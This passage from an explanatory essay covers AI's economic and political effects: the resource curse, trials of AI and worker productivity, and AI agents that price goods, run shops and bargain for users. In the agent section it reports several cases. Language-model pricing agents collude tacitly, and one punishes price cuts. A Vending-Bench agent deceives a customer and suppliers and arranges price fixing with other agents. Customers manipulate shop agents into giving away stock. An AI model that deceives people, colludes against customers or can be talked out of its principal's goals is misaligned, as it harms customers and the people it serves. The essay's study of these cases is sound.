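A field experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo provides more direct evidence that taxes give people a reason to demand a say. *The participation dividend of taxation* describes a campaign to collect property tax in randomly chosen neighborhoods of a large city where most people had never paid a formal tax. The study covered 356 neighborhoods. The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%. It also made residents about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town hall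 meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31%. Because so few owners paid, being asked to pay may have mattered more than paying.

The experiment measured whether citizens spoke up, but a government that needed their money less might feel freer to ignore them. Introducing a tax in a fragile state may also have different effects from abolishing one in an old democracy, where people are used to being heard. Ross also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

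If taxes give people a voice, the choice of tax could matter politically as well as economically. People living on dividends or a basic income would still pay the consumption tax that Korinek and Lockwood favor, and they would know what the government was taking from them. But the government would be getting back money it could have kept, so citizens might keep making demands without any financial leverage.

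### Norway, Botswana and Alaska

Norway is the standard example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Drago and Laine quote the economist Steinar Holden, who points out that when Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with an honest bureaucracy and a critical press. Its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each citizen. But Norway never stopped needing its workers. Most adults have jobs and pay high taxes, and oil supplies less than a third of the government's revenue. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a windfall well, but it has not faced the situation that Drago and Laine fear.

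Botswana came somewhat closer. In 1995 its mineral exports, mostly diamonds, equaled 35% of its output, the highest figure in Ross's list of countries. Diamond mines employ few people, and the government takes a large part of the profit. Botswana has still held regular elections since independence in 1966, and the governing party gave up power peacefully when it lost for the first time in 2024. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson attribute Botswana's success partly to much older institutions, including public assemblies where people could criticize their chiefs. The diamond money paid for roads, schools and clinics. But Botswana remains one of the world's most unequal countries and has high unemployment, so voting did not ensure that everyone earned a living.

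Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, tested whether already being democratic protects a country from oil's political effects. They compared each of 12 countries that had an oil shock with a weighted mix of similar countries that had not. Most of the 12 became less democratic in the long run than their comparison group, but those that were already highly democratic did not. Twelve countries are too few to settle the matter, and Lall's reanalysis of another study suggests that since 1980 oil and similar revenues have destabilized democracies as well as prolonged dictatorships. Strong institutions may not be essential for democracy to survive oil wealth, since Timor-Leste became a lasting democracy with few of them while depending on oil and gas for most of its income.

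Alaska is the closest existing model for sharing machine income with everyone. The state saves part of its oil revenue in the Alaska Permanent Fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The fund has grown to $91.9 billion and supplies about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). The governor's office announced in *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) that nearly 600,000 people would each receive $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs that year. That payment is less than 1% of the roughly $150,000 the fund holds per recipient.

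Alaska's dividend does not seem to have stopped people from working. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a mix of similar states and found no fall in the share of people with jobs, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey estimated in 2016 that the dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 people a year out of poverty. These results come from payments of one or two thousand dollars, too small to live on, so they are weak evidence of how people would behave if dividends replaced wages.

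The politics of the dividend are less encouraging. The legislature decides each year how much to pay. Keithley (2026), a critic of the cuts, calculates in *The Friday column* that the formula still in state law would have produced a check of about $3,900. The difference between that and the dividend actually paid, about $1.8 billion in total, went to the state budget. Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, and its legislators have preferred smaller dividends to new taxes. The cuts went through even though nearly every voter lost money. This is evidence against the idea that a payment is politically safe because everyone gets it, although the money paid for public services and did not enrich the state's rulers. Alaskans own no part of the fund, whereas under universal basic capital they might own a share that they could refuse to give up.

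### Why rulers shared the vote

Understanding why rulers gave ordinary people the vote may help predict what would make them take it away. One theory, which Acemoglu and Robinson set out in 2000, is that elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. A frightened elite could promise to share its wealth, but nobody would believe the promise, because the elite could break it once the unrest ended. Giving people the vote made the promise credible. France adopted universal male suffrage during the revolution of 1848, and Britain's Reform Act of 1832 followed widespread riots.

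Other scholars emphasize war, because rulers who needed millions of soldiers had to offer them something in return. Britain, for example, gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after two years of conscription. Drago and Laine give the much older example of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small ruling elite could fight with it. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole populations, and power and wealth spread more evenly.

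A third explanation is that industrial economies needed educated workers. Oded Galor and Omer Moav argue that factory owners supported public schools because skilled workers made their machines more profitable. Educated workers were then better able to organize and demand rights. This theory is the closest to Drago and Laine's and implies the bleakest forecast.

| Why people got the vote | What happens if human work loses its value | What to watch |
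| --- | --- | --- |
| Elites feared revolt | People keep the vote while taking it away would be dangerous | Automated policing and surveillance |
| States needed mass armies | People lose influence when machines replace soldiers, whatever happens to other jobs | The number of people needed to fight a war or carry out a coup |
| Industry needed educated workers | Governments lose interest in schooling first, and rights may weaken later | Public spending on education compared with other services |

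None of these theories fits every case. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a revolution, a mass army or a sudden need for female factory workers. English farm laborers fed the country for centuries, but most could not vote until 1884. They were poor, scattered and hard to organize, which suggests that being needed gives people power only if they can threaten to stop work together.

The theory about armies has already had a partial test. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and most of Western Europe did so after the Cold War. Governments no longer needed millions of soldiers, but they did not take the vote away. One explanation is that a government may find the vote too risky to abolish even after its original reasons for granting it are gone. Another is that governments still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers. Full automation would distinguish between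 these explanations, because it would remove the need for workers and most of the need for taxpayers.

### What no past ruler could do without

Iran's revolution shows how much an oil state still depended on its workers and soldiers. The Shah had enormous oil revenues and a large, well-equipped army. In late 1978 oil workers went on strike and stopped the exports that paid for the government, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral. If the oil industry and the army had been automated, there would have been no oil workers to strike, and the army might not have stood aside. Historical estimates of the resource curse come from countries where people could still strike or refuse to fight, so they could greatly understate how severe the curse would be if rulers needed neither workers nor soldiers.

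The examples of oil states could also make the danger look greater than it is. Many oil rulers have governed poor countries, where decent public services would have taken a large share of their income. In a much richer economy, those services would take a smaller share. Ross's finding that oil did less harm in richer countries supports this, though those countries also tended to have better institutions.

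The evidence is thin for either conclusion. Only 49 countries produced at least $100 of oil per person in 2006, and the harmful effect, if there is one, has existed only since around 1980. Those countries have all faced the same swings in the oil price, so they are not fully independent cases. No earlier technology, including the steam engine and the computer, replaced all human labor, so history cannot show whether a state that needed nobody's labor would treat people slightly or much worse than an oil state does.

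Drago and Laine do not think the curse is inevitable, and they propose three responses, which they call avert, diffuse and democratize. Averting means building defenses against AI catastrophes, partly so that governments have less reason to centralize control of AI in the name of security. Diffusing means developing AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and later giving everyone AI that serves them personally. Democratizing means making institutions more responsive to citizens before the pressure on those institutions grows.

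Diffusion would preserve people's leverage only while they added something that AI could not do alone. After that, their leverage would depend on each person owning or controlling an AI system that earned money. Democratization has more historical support, both from Norway and Botswana and from Masi and Ricciuti's comparison, but those countries had a head start. Norway had been an independent democracy for 64 years when it found oil in 1969, while Drago and Laine think AGI could arrive within a few years.

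## Experiments on which workers gain from AI

Drago and Laine propose diffusion as one remedy, and it depends on AI making ordinary people more productive. Researchers can test this by giving AI to some workers, withholding it from others and comparing their output. In most early trials, the weakest workers gained the most. Later results are mixed, and few trials measured workers' incomes.

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang ran the best-known early trial, the writing experiment that Barr describes. Their 444 participants were all college-educated professionals, and those who had done worst without AI improved the most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2023) studied 5,179 customer-support workers who received an AI assistant in stages, so they could compare workers who had it with those still waiting. The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 14% on average.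 The increase was 34% for novices and low-skilled workers, and close to zero for the most experienced. Workers with the assistant and two months in the job did as well as workers without it who had more than six months in the job.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond think the assistant spread the best workers' methods to everyone else. If so, the best workers supplied much of the value even though their own output barely rose.

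*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reviews two larger trials with similar results. Among 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, AI improved work quality by about 43% in the weaker half and 17% in the stronger half. Among 4,867 software developers, an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, and less experienced developers gained more.

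Each of these trials compared workers within a single occupation, whom employers had already screened. The results therefore can't show whether AI would let someone without a degree do work that normally goes to graduates.

### People with less education

To answer that question, Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, for their own experiment in late 2025. The less educated group had finished high school but completed less than half of a further degree. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business such as a cafeteria, along with a report containing text, a figure and a table. They had to diagnose the problem and propose a solution, and could earn up to about $18 for doing it well. A randomly chosen group could also chat with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which already had the report.

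The table gives average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of one standard deviation moves an average person ahead of 84% of the group. Zero is the average score of less educated people who never had the assistant.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main task, without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
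| Main task, with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Later questions, never had AI | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Later questions, AI now removed | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The assistant raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations in the less educated group and 0.834 in the more educated group. This narrowed the gap between the groups by about three quarters, from 0.548 standard deviations to 0.139, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Less educated people with AI did far better than more educated people without it. The true effect may be larger, because about 13% of the people who were supposed to work without AI seem to have used it anyway. An AI model graded the answers and could have favored AI-written text, but two economics students graded a tenth of the answers without knowing who had used AI, and their grades largely agreed with the model's.

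Cruces and colleagues then took the assistant away and asked everyone about the case they had just worked on. Among less educated people, those who had used AI scored 0.171 higher than those who had not. Among more educated people, the difference was 0.071, which could be chance. People who had used AI therefore did no worse after losing it than people who had never had it, but most of their advantage disappeared and a clear education gap returned.

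Even the small lasting gain is weak evidence of learning, since someone who had read the AI's correct diagnosis a few minutes earlier could repeat it. The time people spent also seems to have mattered. Heavy users of the assistant who spent longer on the task scored 0.732 higher on the later questions than the comparison group, which had used little AI and spent little time. Heavy users who spent less time scored only 0.065 higher than the comparison group, though both groups of heavy users had done equally well on the main task. Participants chose how long to spend, so some of the difference may reflect who they were.

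The two education groups sent about the same number of messages to the assistant. But the more educated participants gave it more detailed instructions and were 10 percentage points less likely to paste its text straight into their answers.

### When AI gives advice

Pasting the AI's answer worked well in Argentina but would not have helped much in Kenya, where Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment with 640 entrepreneurs. They gave a random group an AI business assistant based on GPT-4 and then measured revenue and profit. The published paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect. Entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%.

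Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Rembrand Koning, one of the researchers, told the workplace publication Charter that out of ten suggestions, six might be terrible and only two good, so the benefit goes to people who can pick out the good ones. Koning distinguishes between AI that produces the output of a job and AI that produces an input to the job. A support worker can send the AI's reply to the customer, but a shop owner still has to decide whether to cut prices, and then bears the consequences.

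This distinction fits most of the results so far. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies of AI and performance gaps. The gap narrowed in seven, which covered advertising copy, legal work, coding, consulting, professional writing, customer support and taxi driving. It widened in three, which covered investment analysis, entrepreneurship and competitive debating. These counts are weak evidence about the economy as a whole, because researchers tend to choose tasks that have a clear end product and are easy to grade.

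Charter also reports that MIT has disowned a widely cited study in which AI appeared to help the best materials scientists most. The university has "no confidence in the veracity of the research," so the study should not be used as evidence for either side.

How a company uses AI can also matter more than what the AI can do. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment in which a chatbot screened out uninterested customers for 40 sales workers, which left the workers with the harder cases. The less skilled workers slowed down, while the more skilled worked as fast as before or faster.

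Schools can also use AI to teach. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a randomized trial with 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Teachers used an AI tutor in half of their lessons for eight weeks, and mathematics scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.49. A tutor like this could help poor countries catch up with rich ones, but the average gain does not show whether gaps between classmates grew or shrank.

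Who gains from AI may depend on a skill that schools don't already measure. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with AI or with traditional materials. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained from AI. The people who gained were good at getting useful answers from it and checking them, while people who were bad at this gained little or lost. Giving participants diagrams of the main concepts reduced the spread in results, so better teaching or better-designed tools might help people who fall behind.

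### Agents and experienced users

An AI agent carries out multi-step jobs itself, while a chat assistant mainly answers questions. So far, people who know the subject appear to get more out of agents than novices do, even though an agent does more of the work for its user. The evidence for this comes mostly from usage data rather than experiments.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent. Novices' sessions reached a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for everyone from intermediate users to experts, so most of the benefit came from a working knowledge of the subject. Being a programmer mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. These results suggest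 that an accountant who knows how to reconcile a set of books can get an agent to write a program for it without being a programmer.

Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind and value, but the study was observational. An AI model also judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so a smooth session could have made the user look more expert.

Usage data from Cursor, another coding tool, point the same way. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, written by Schulz for the company, summarizes a study by the economist Suproteem Sarkar in which senior developers accepted the agent's code more often than junior ones, while juniors accepted more of the simpler autocomplete suggestions. Developers don't necessarily benefit from the code they accept, and juniors might reject more of the agent's code because they don't trust themselves to check it. But Cruces and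 colleagues also cite a study of more than 160,000 developers in which the productivity gains from AI went mainly to experienced ones.

The best-known experiment with experienced developers found that AI slowed them down. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports that 16 developers, working on projects they knew well, took 19% longer with the tools of early 2025, although they had expected to be 20% to 24% faster. Those tools are now far out of date. METR (2026), the research organization that ran the trial, has had trouble repeating it because of selection problems. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, so that more developers will follow the rules.

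Agents may also make it harder for novices to become experts. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a website with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that left them to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent helped students finish the first task, and they preferred it, but those who used it understood their code less well and were no better prepared to extend it without the agent. If people who know the subject gain more from agents, but using agents discourages people from learning it, today's experts could keep their advantage for longer than the early chatbot trials suggested.

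The user's skill also still matters in negotiation. In *Agentic Interactions*, an experiment by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra, people wrote instructions for AI agents that bargained on their behalf. The results depended on who had written the instructions, and they were at least as unequal as when people bargained for themselves.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 647 customer-service workers at Alibaba in August 2024. Nearly half of them supervised an AI agent that handled standard inquiries, and stepped in when it failed. Chats became shorter, but customers gave the ones eligible for AI substantially lower ratings. Alibaba paid these workers for each eligible chat whether they or the AI resolved it, so they kept their pay for work they no longer had to do, though the company could have chosen to stop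 paying them for it.

Large gains for individuals can also shrink before they reach the market. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which uses data on more than 100,000 developers, estimates that autocomplete and two kinds of agent together raised the number of code changes by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%.

### How a gap can narrow and then widen

A trial tests AI at one level of ability, and the result can reverse as the AI improves. Benzell and Myers show this with a model in which a job has two tasks and workers use AI for a task only if it does that task better than they do. In the simplest version, output is the square root of the product of the two skills.

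Suppose a strong worker has a skill of 9 at both analysis and dealing with clients, and a weak worker has a skill of 4 at both. AI can do only the analysis.

| AI's skill at analysis | Weak worker's output | Strong worker's output | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 36 | 12 | 18 | 6 |

At first, only the weak worker benefits. Once the AI outperforms both workers at analysis, they both use it, and the strong worker's skill with clients becomes more valuable. Judging by a trial with the first AI, the technology would seem to reduce inequality, but a later version would make the absolute gap in output larger than it was to begin with. The relative gap does not widen again, because the strong worker produces 1.5 times as much as the weak worker in each of the last three rows. It would widen too if the two tasks were stronger complements.

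The result also depends on whether the same people are good at both tasks. Suppose one worker has a skill of 16 at analysis and 4 at dealing with clients, and produces 8, while another has a skill of 4 at analysis and 9 at dealing with clients, and produces 6. An AI with a skill of 9 at dealing with clients helps only the first worker, whose output rises to 12, so the gap grows from 2 to 6 straight away.

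Benzell and Myers assume that workers know when the AI is better than they are. As they acknowledge, some experiments contradict this, including the one in Kenya, where weak performers lost money by following the AI's advice. People who misjudge the AI could fall behind even when their model predicts that they will catch up.

### Why a narrower gap does not settle wages

Pay depends on how many other people can do the same job, and a trial usually holds that number fixed. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, use this to explain why accounting clerks and inventory clerks fared differently. Their model treats a job as a bundle of tasks that one person has to do, and assumes that anyone who can do the hard tasks can also do the easy ones, but not the reverse. Automation therefore has opposite effects depending on whether it takes over the hard tasks or the easy ones.

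Suppose 1,000 tax preparers earn $30 an hour, and people without their training earn $24 elsewhere. Each tax return takes one hour of typing in figures, two of ordinary calculations and one of difficult points of law. Only the legal work requires their training. Software then takes over one hour of the work at almost no cost. Assume halving the price of a return would quadruple the number sold.

| | Before | Software types in the figures | Software handles the points of law |
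| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours of human work per return | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Price of a return | $120 | $104 | $72 |
| Hourly pay | $30 | $35 | $24 |
| Number of preparers | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 2,080 |

If the job loses its easy task, outsiders still cannot do the job, so the same 1,000 people complete a third more returns and earn about 15% more, even though the price falls. If the job loses its hard task, anyone can do the job, and people join until the pay is no better than elsewhere.

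A trial of the second kind of software would correctly show that novices had caught up with experts. The pay gap would also disappear, but only because experts' pay would fall by $6 an hour to the $24 that novices already earned. The benefit would go to people who need a tax return.

The example depends heavily on how customers respond to lower prices. If halving the price raised sales by only 41%, even the software that types in the figures would lower pay to $24, and about 30 preparers would leave. Autor and Thompson rule this out by assuming a strong response. They accept that weak demand is another plausible explanation for the falling number of accounting clerks.

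Autor and Thompson studied 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured the expertise each task required by how rare and specialized the words in its description were. They found that wages rose by 18% when the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, and fell by a similar amount when it declined. Employment tended to move in the opposite direction from wages.

In their 2026 lecture slides, Autor and Thompson add the examples of taxi drivers and proofreaders. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs grew 249% and their wages rose 16%, compared with 49% and 20% in other occupations. The number of proofreaders fell 60%, and their wages rose 44%. This fits the idea that navigation software replaced drivers' knowledge of the streets, while spell-checkers took over the simplest part of proofreading. But ride-hailing apps also created new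 demand for drivers, and average pay among proofreaders could have risen partly because the lowest paid left.

The same task can be the hard part of one job and a chore in another. When an AI agent writes code, an accountant has more time for accounting, but a junior programmer's skill becomes less scarce. Automation's effect on an occupation can also reverse over time. Inventory software took over the more expert parts of warehouse work at Amazon, and Autor and Thompson expect that robots could now take over the simpler parts, leaving fewer, more technical and better-paid jobs.

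In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, the economist Lichtinger points out that trials give everyone the same task, whereas junior and senior workers usually do different ones. For example, a junior lawyer drafts memos while a partner looks after clients. An experiment in which both write memos with AI may show the junior catching up, but a real firm might let AI write the memos and hire fewer juniors. Trials that give workers a tool can't capture that hiring decision. They also give the tool to people who might never have used it otherwise, whereas AI use in the US rises steeply with income and education, according to *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026).

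Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum have tried to combine AI's effects on productivity and on entry into occupations in one model of the labor market. AI's predicted productivity gains are larger in occupations that require more expertise, which widens wage gaps, but AI also makes those occupations easier for other people to enter, which narrows the gaps. Lichtinger expects different effects to be larger in different parts of the economy.

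## Experiments with AI agents that trade, price and run businesses

In some experiments an AI agent makes business decisions itself, whereas in most trials of AI at work a person decides what to do with the AI's output. Researchers give the agent a product to price, a shop to run or belongings to sell, tell it what the person or company it acts for wants, and watch what it does. These experiments come closest to a direct test of whether automated firms would drift from their owners' wishes.

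An AI agent may misread its instructions. For example, a shop agent told to make a profit may give its stock to anyone who asks. An agent may also pursue its stated goal harmfully, such as by cheating customers to raise profit, or pursue a goal that nobody gave it. More capable models should misread instructions less often, but they could also be better at profitable cheating.

### Pricing agents

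In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three other economists had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs tried different prices and kept track of which earned the most. After long training, they settled on prices above the competitive level, and when one cut its price, the other cut its own for several rounds. The economists had not told the programs to collude or given them a way to communicate. Skeptics doubted that firms would use programs that took so long to train and were easy for competitors to exploit.

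Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with language models, which need no such training. Two sellers offer similar products and set prices at the same time, round after round. If a unit costs $1 to make, the demand formula in the study gives roughly these profits per round:

| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
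| --- | --- | --- |
| Both charge $1.47 (competitive price) | $22 | $22 |
| Both charge $1.92 (monopoly price) | $34 | $34 |
| First charges $1.66, second charges $1.92 | $41 | $20 |

At the competitive price, neither seller can gain by changing only its own price. Both earn more at the monopoly price, but each could then gain by undercutting the other.

Each seller's agent ran on GPT-4. The instructions made long-run profit its top priority and did not mention collusion or say that the competitor was an AI. The agent saw up to 100 past rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Fish and colleagues ran the 300-round market 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but they were higher with the version that repeated that profit came first, and profits with that version were close to a monopolist's.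 The other version mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. A firm could therefore raise its customers' prices by changing an innocent-looking sentence in its agent's instructions.

The agents' notes sometimes warned against price wars. To test whether these warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned the market to an earlier point, added such a warning to an agent's notes and ran the market again. Prices rose substantially. The August 2026 version of the study reports that the main findings also hold for the newer GPT-5.2.

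High prices alone do not prove that the agents are colluding. A cartel holds together because its members punish anyone who undercuts them. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for punishment by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price, and comparing how the other seller set prices in the copy and in the original. Of nine models prompted to set prices, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a seller maximizing only current profit would have matched about 37% of it. But GPT-5.2 agents reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. The eight sessions were shorter than those of Fish and colleagues, and prices were still falling at the end of two of them.

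The other models mostly followed rules of thumb that ignored the competitor. Most of them priced differently, relative to the market, when Tran and Yu multiplied the currency unit by ten. Customers pay the same whether rules of thumb or threats of retaliation keep prices high, but rules of thumb make it easier for a new seller to bring prices down, because it can undercut the others without starting a price war.

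Training can teach a model a habit that discourages competitors from cutting prices. Tran and Yu trained a small model against a competitor that often undercut it, and the model learned to copy price cuts. When they paired it with a copy of itself, the two kept prices high and made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs. This result is a reason to worry about competing firms renting the same model.

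Differences between sellers usually help customers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in a similar market, using the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. They called agents patient if they were instructed to maximize long-term profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one running on a smaller model | 21% |
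| One patient agent and one that maximizes current profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

When one model was larger than the other, customers still faced high prices because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Adding competitors protected customers once there were at least four. This evidence suggests that pricing agents are most dangerous in markets that are already concentrated.

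How a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets where sellers offer identical goods and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most older learning programs end up pricing near cost in these markets. Language model agents that chose a price every round from a full record of past prices kept prices high against each other. Agents that saw a summary and revised their pricing plan only every 25 rounds moved toward the competitive price. Regulators who inspected only the model and its instructions would miss this difference.

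All these markets are much simpler than real ones. Demand never shifts, no new sellers enter, and no one complains to regulators. But some evidence comes from real firms. Keppo and colleagues cite a study in which algorithmic pricing raised profit margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. Fish and colleagues cite another in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster, though those firms may also differ from others in ways besides their pricing methods.

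The sellers in these experiments asked their agents for long-run profit, and they got it when prices rose together. The agents caused harm by pursuing the goal they were given, but the harm fell on customers while the owners benefited. Such pricing would move income from buyers to shareholders even if every agent stayed under its owner's control.

### Agents that run shops

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, run with the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs, tested business decisions beyond pricing. For about a month in 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which told the model that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit from popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The model lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

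The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with losses largely disappeared after the shop got newer models and better tools, and that the shop expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was a rule requiring the agent to research prices and delivery times before making an offer.

Anthropic also added an AI chief executive to impose discipline, with little success. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared its weaknesses. Other firms that have an AI supervise a copy of itself could face the same problem.

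Both agents were ready to agree on a price for onions to be delivered later, until an employee told them such contracts were illegal. US law has banned them since 1958. The shopkeeper also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. Wall Street Journal reporters who tried the system manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

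Most of these failures came from misread instructions. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. Many customers tried to trick the agent, which made the test harder than ordinary shopkeeping, but people also made it easier by stocking the shelves and stepping in when things went wrong.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco store managed by an AI called Luna. According to *World's first AI store manager*, Luna had a budget of $100,000, signed the lease, haggled with suppliers and hired staff. In August it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that people reviewed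 the decision and carried it out.

By September the store was losing money fast and a visitor found no customers, according to Slashdot. Luna may not have failed its principal, because Andon Labs may want attention more than sales. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the store except marketing. An Andon Labs café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, did better in its opening weeks (PYMNTS, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, 2026), though novelty may have drawn the early customers.

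Andon Labs' Vending-Bench has produced the opposite fault, harmful pursuit of the stated goal. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, with instructions to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance. In a February 2026 round, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, a record at the time. It promised a customer a refund and never paid it, which a real owner would be liable for, and it falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them. In a version with competing machines, it persuaded the other agents to fix prices. However, an instruction to do whatever it takes encourages such behavior, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is in a simulation.

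### Agents that bargain for their users

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, has made a hopeful case for personal agents. It builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people can settle many conflicts by bargaining if bargaining is cheap enough. Suppose a bar earns $300 a night from loud music, and each of 100 neighbors would pay $5 for quiet. If every neighbor paid the bar $4, the bar would gain $100 by turning the music off, and each neighbor would gain $1. But if negotiating takes $3 worth of each neighbor's time, the deal isn't worth making. Agents that could negotiate for a few cents would make it worthwhile.

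AI agents that bargain cheaply could give ordinary people some of the influence now held by organized groups and those who can afford lawyers, but only if people's agents are about equally good, serve their users faithfully and can reach agreements.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether better agents get better deals. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each employee received a $100 budget. Their agents then traded for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

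Anthropic ran three more versions of the market alongside the real one. In two of the four, each participant had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so the advantage was 12% to 13%. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

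People with the weaker model did not seem to notice, and they rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results. People who cannot tell that their agent is worse have no reason to switch, so competition between suppliers might not close the gap.

This is direct evidence that wide use of agents does not mean equal benefits. But much of the Opus advantage came at someone else's expense. If everyone had Opus, nobody would have a better agent than anyone else, and the group would benefit from trades that would not otherwise have happened. Giving everyone an equally good agent could therefore matter more than giving everyone a slightly better one.

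In Anthropic's experiment, instructions to bargain hard made no clear difference to prices, whereas in the experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra, the results depended on who had written the agent's instructions. This may be because Claude interviewed each participant with similar questions and Anthropic used the answers to set up the agents, so skill at instructing an AI mattered less. If so, good design can remove one source of inequality and leave the quality of the model as the main one. The participants were Anthropic volunteers trading cheap goods with colleagues, so agents working for companies might bargain much harder.

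Shopping agents can also fail their users without facing a stronger opponent. In Magentic Marketplace, a Microsoft Research simulation, customers' agents looked for services and businesses' agents made offers. The agents came close to the best possible result only when search worked ideally. They also tended to take the first offer they received, whatever its quality. *The internet of agents will make or break democracy*, by metacircuits, treats this bias as a problem of trust. Microsoft's researchers estimated that answering fast gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. Such a market would reward firms for quick computers instead of good service. The agents also misread their instructions, since customers wanted the best offer.

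### When many people's agents share one resource

Coasean bargaining would often involve dozens of agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested groups of agents in 77 scenarios. Each user had a separate agent, and the agents could send messages. The paper compared the results with those of a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5.

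| What users shared | Measure | Coordinator | One agent per user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
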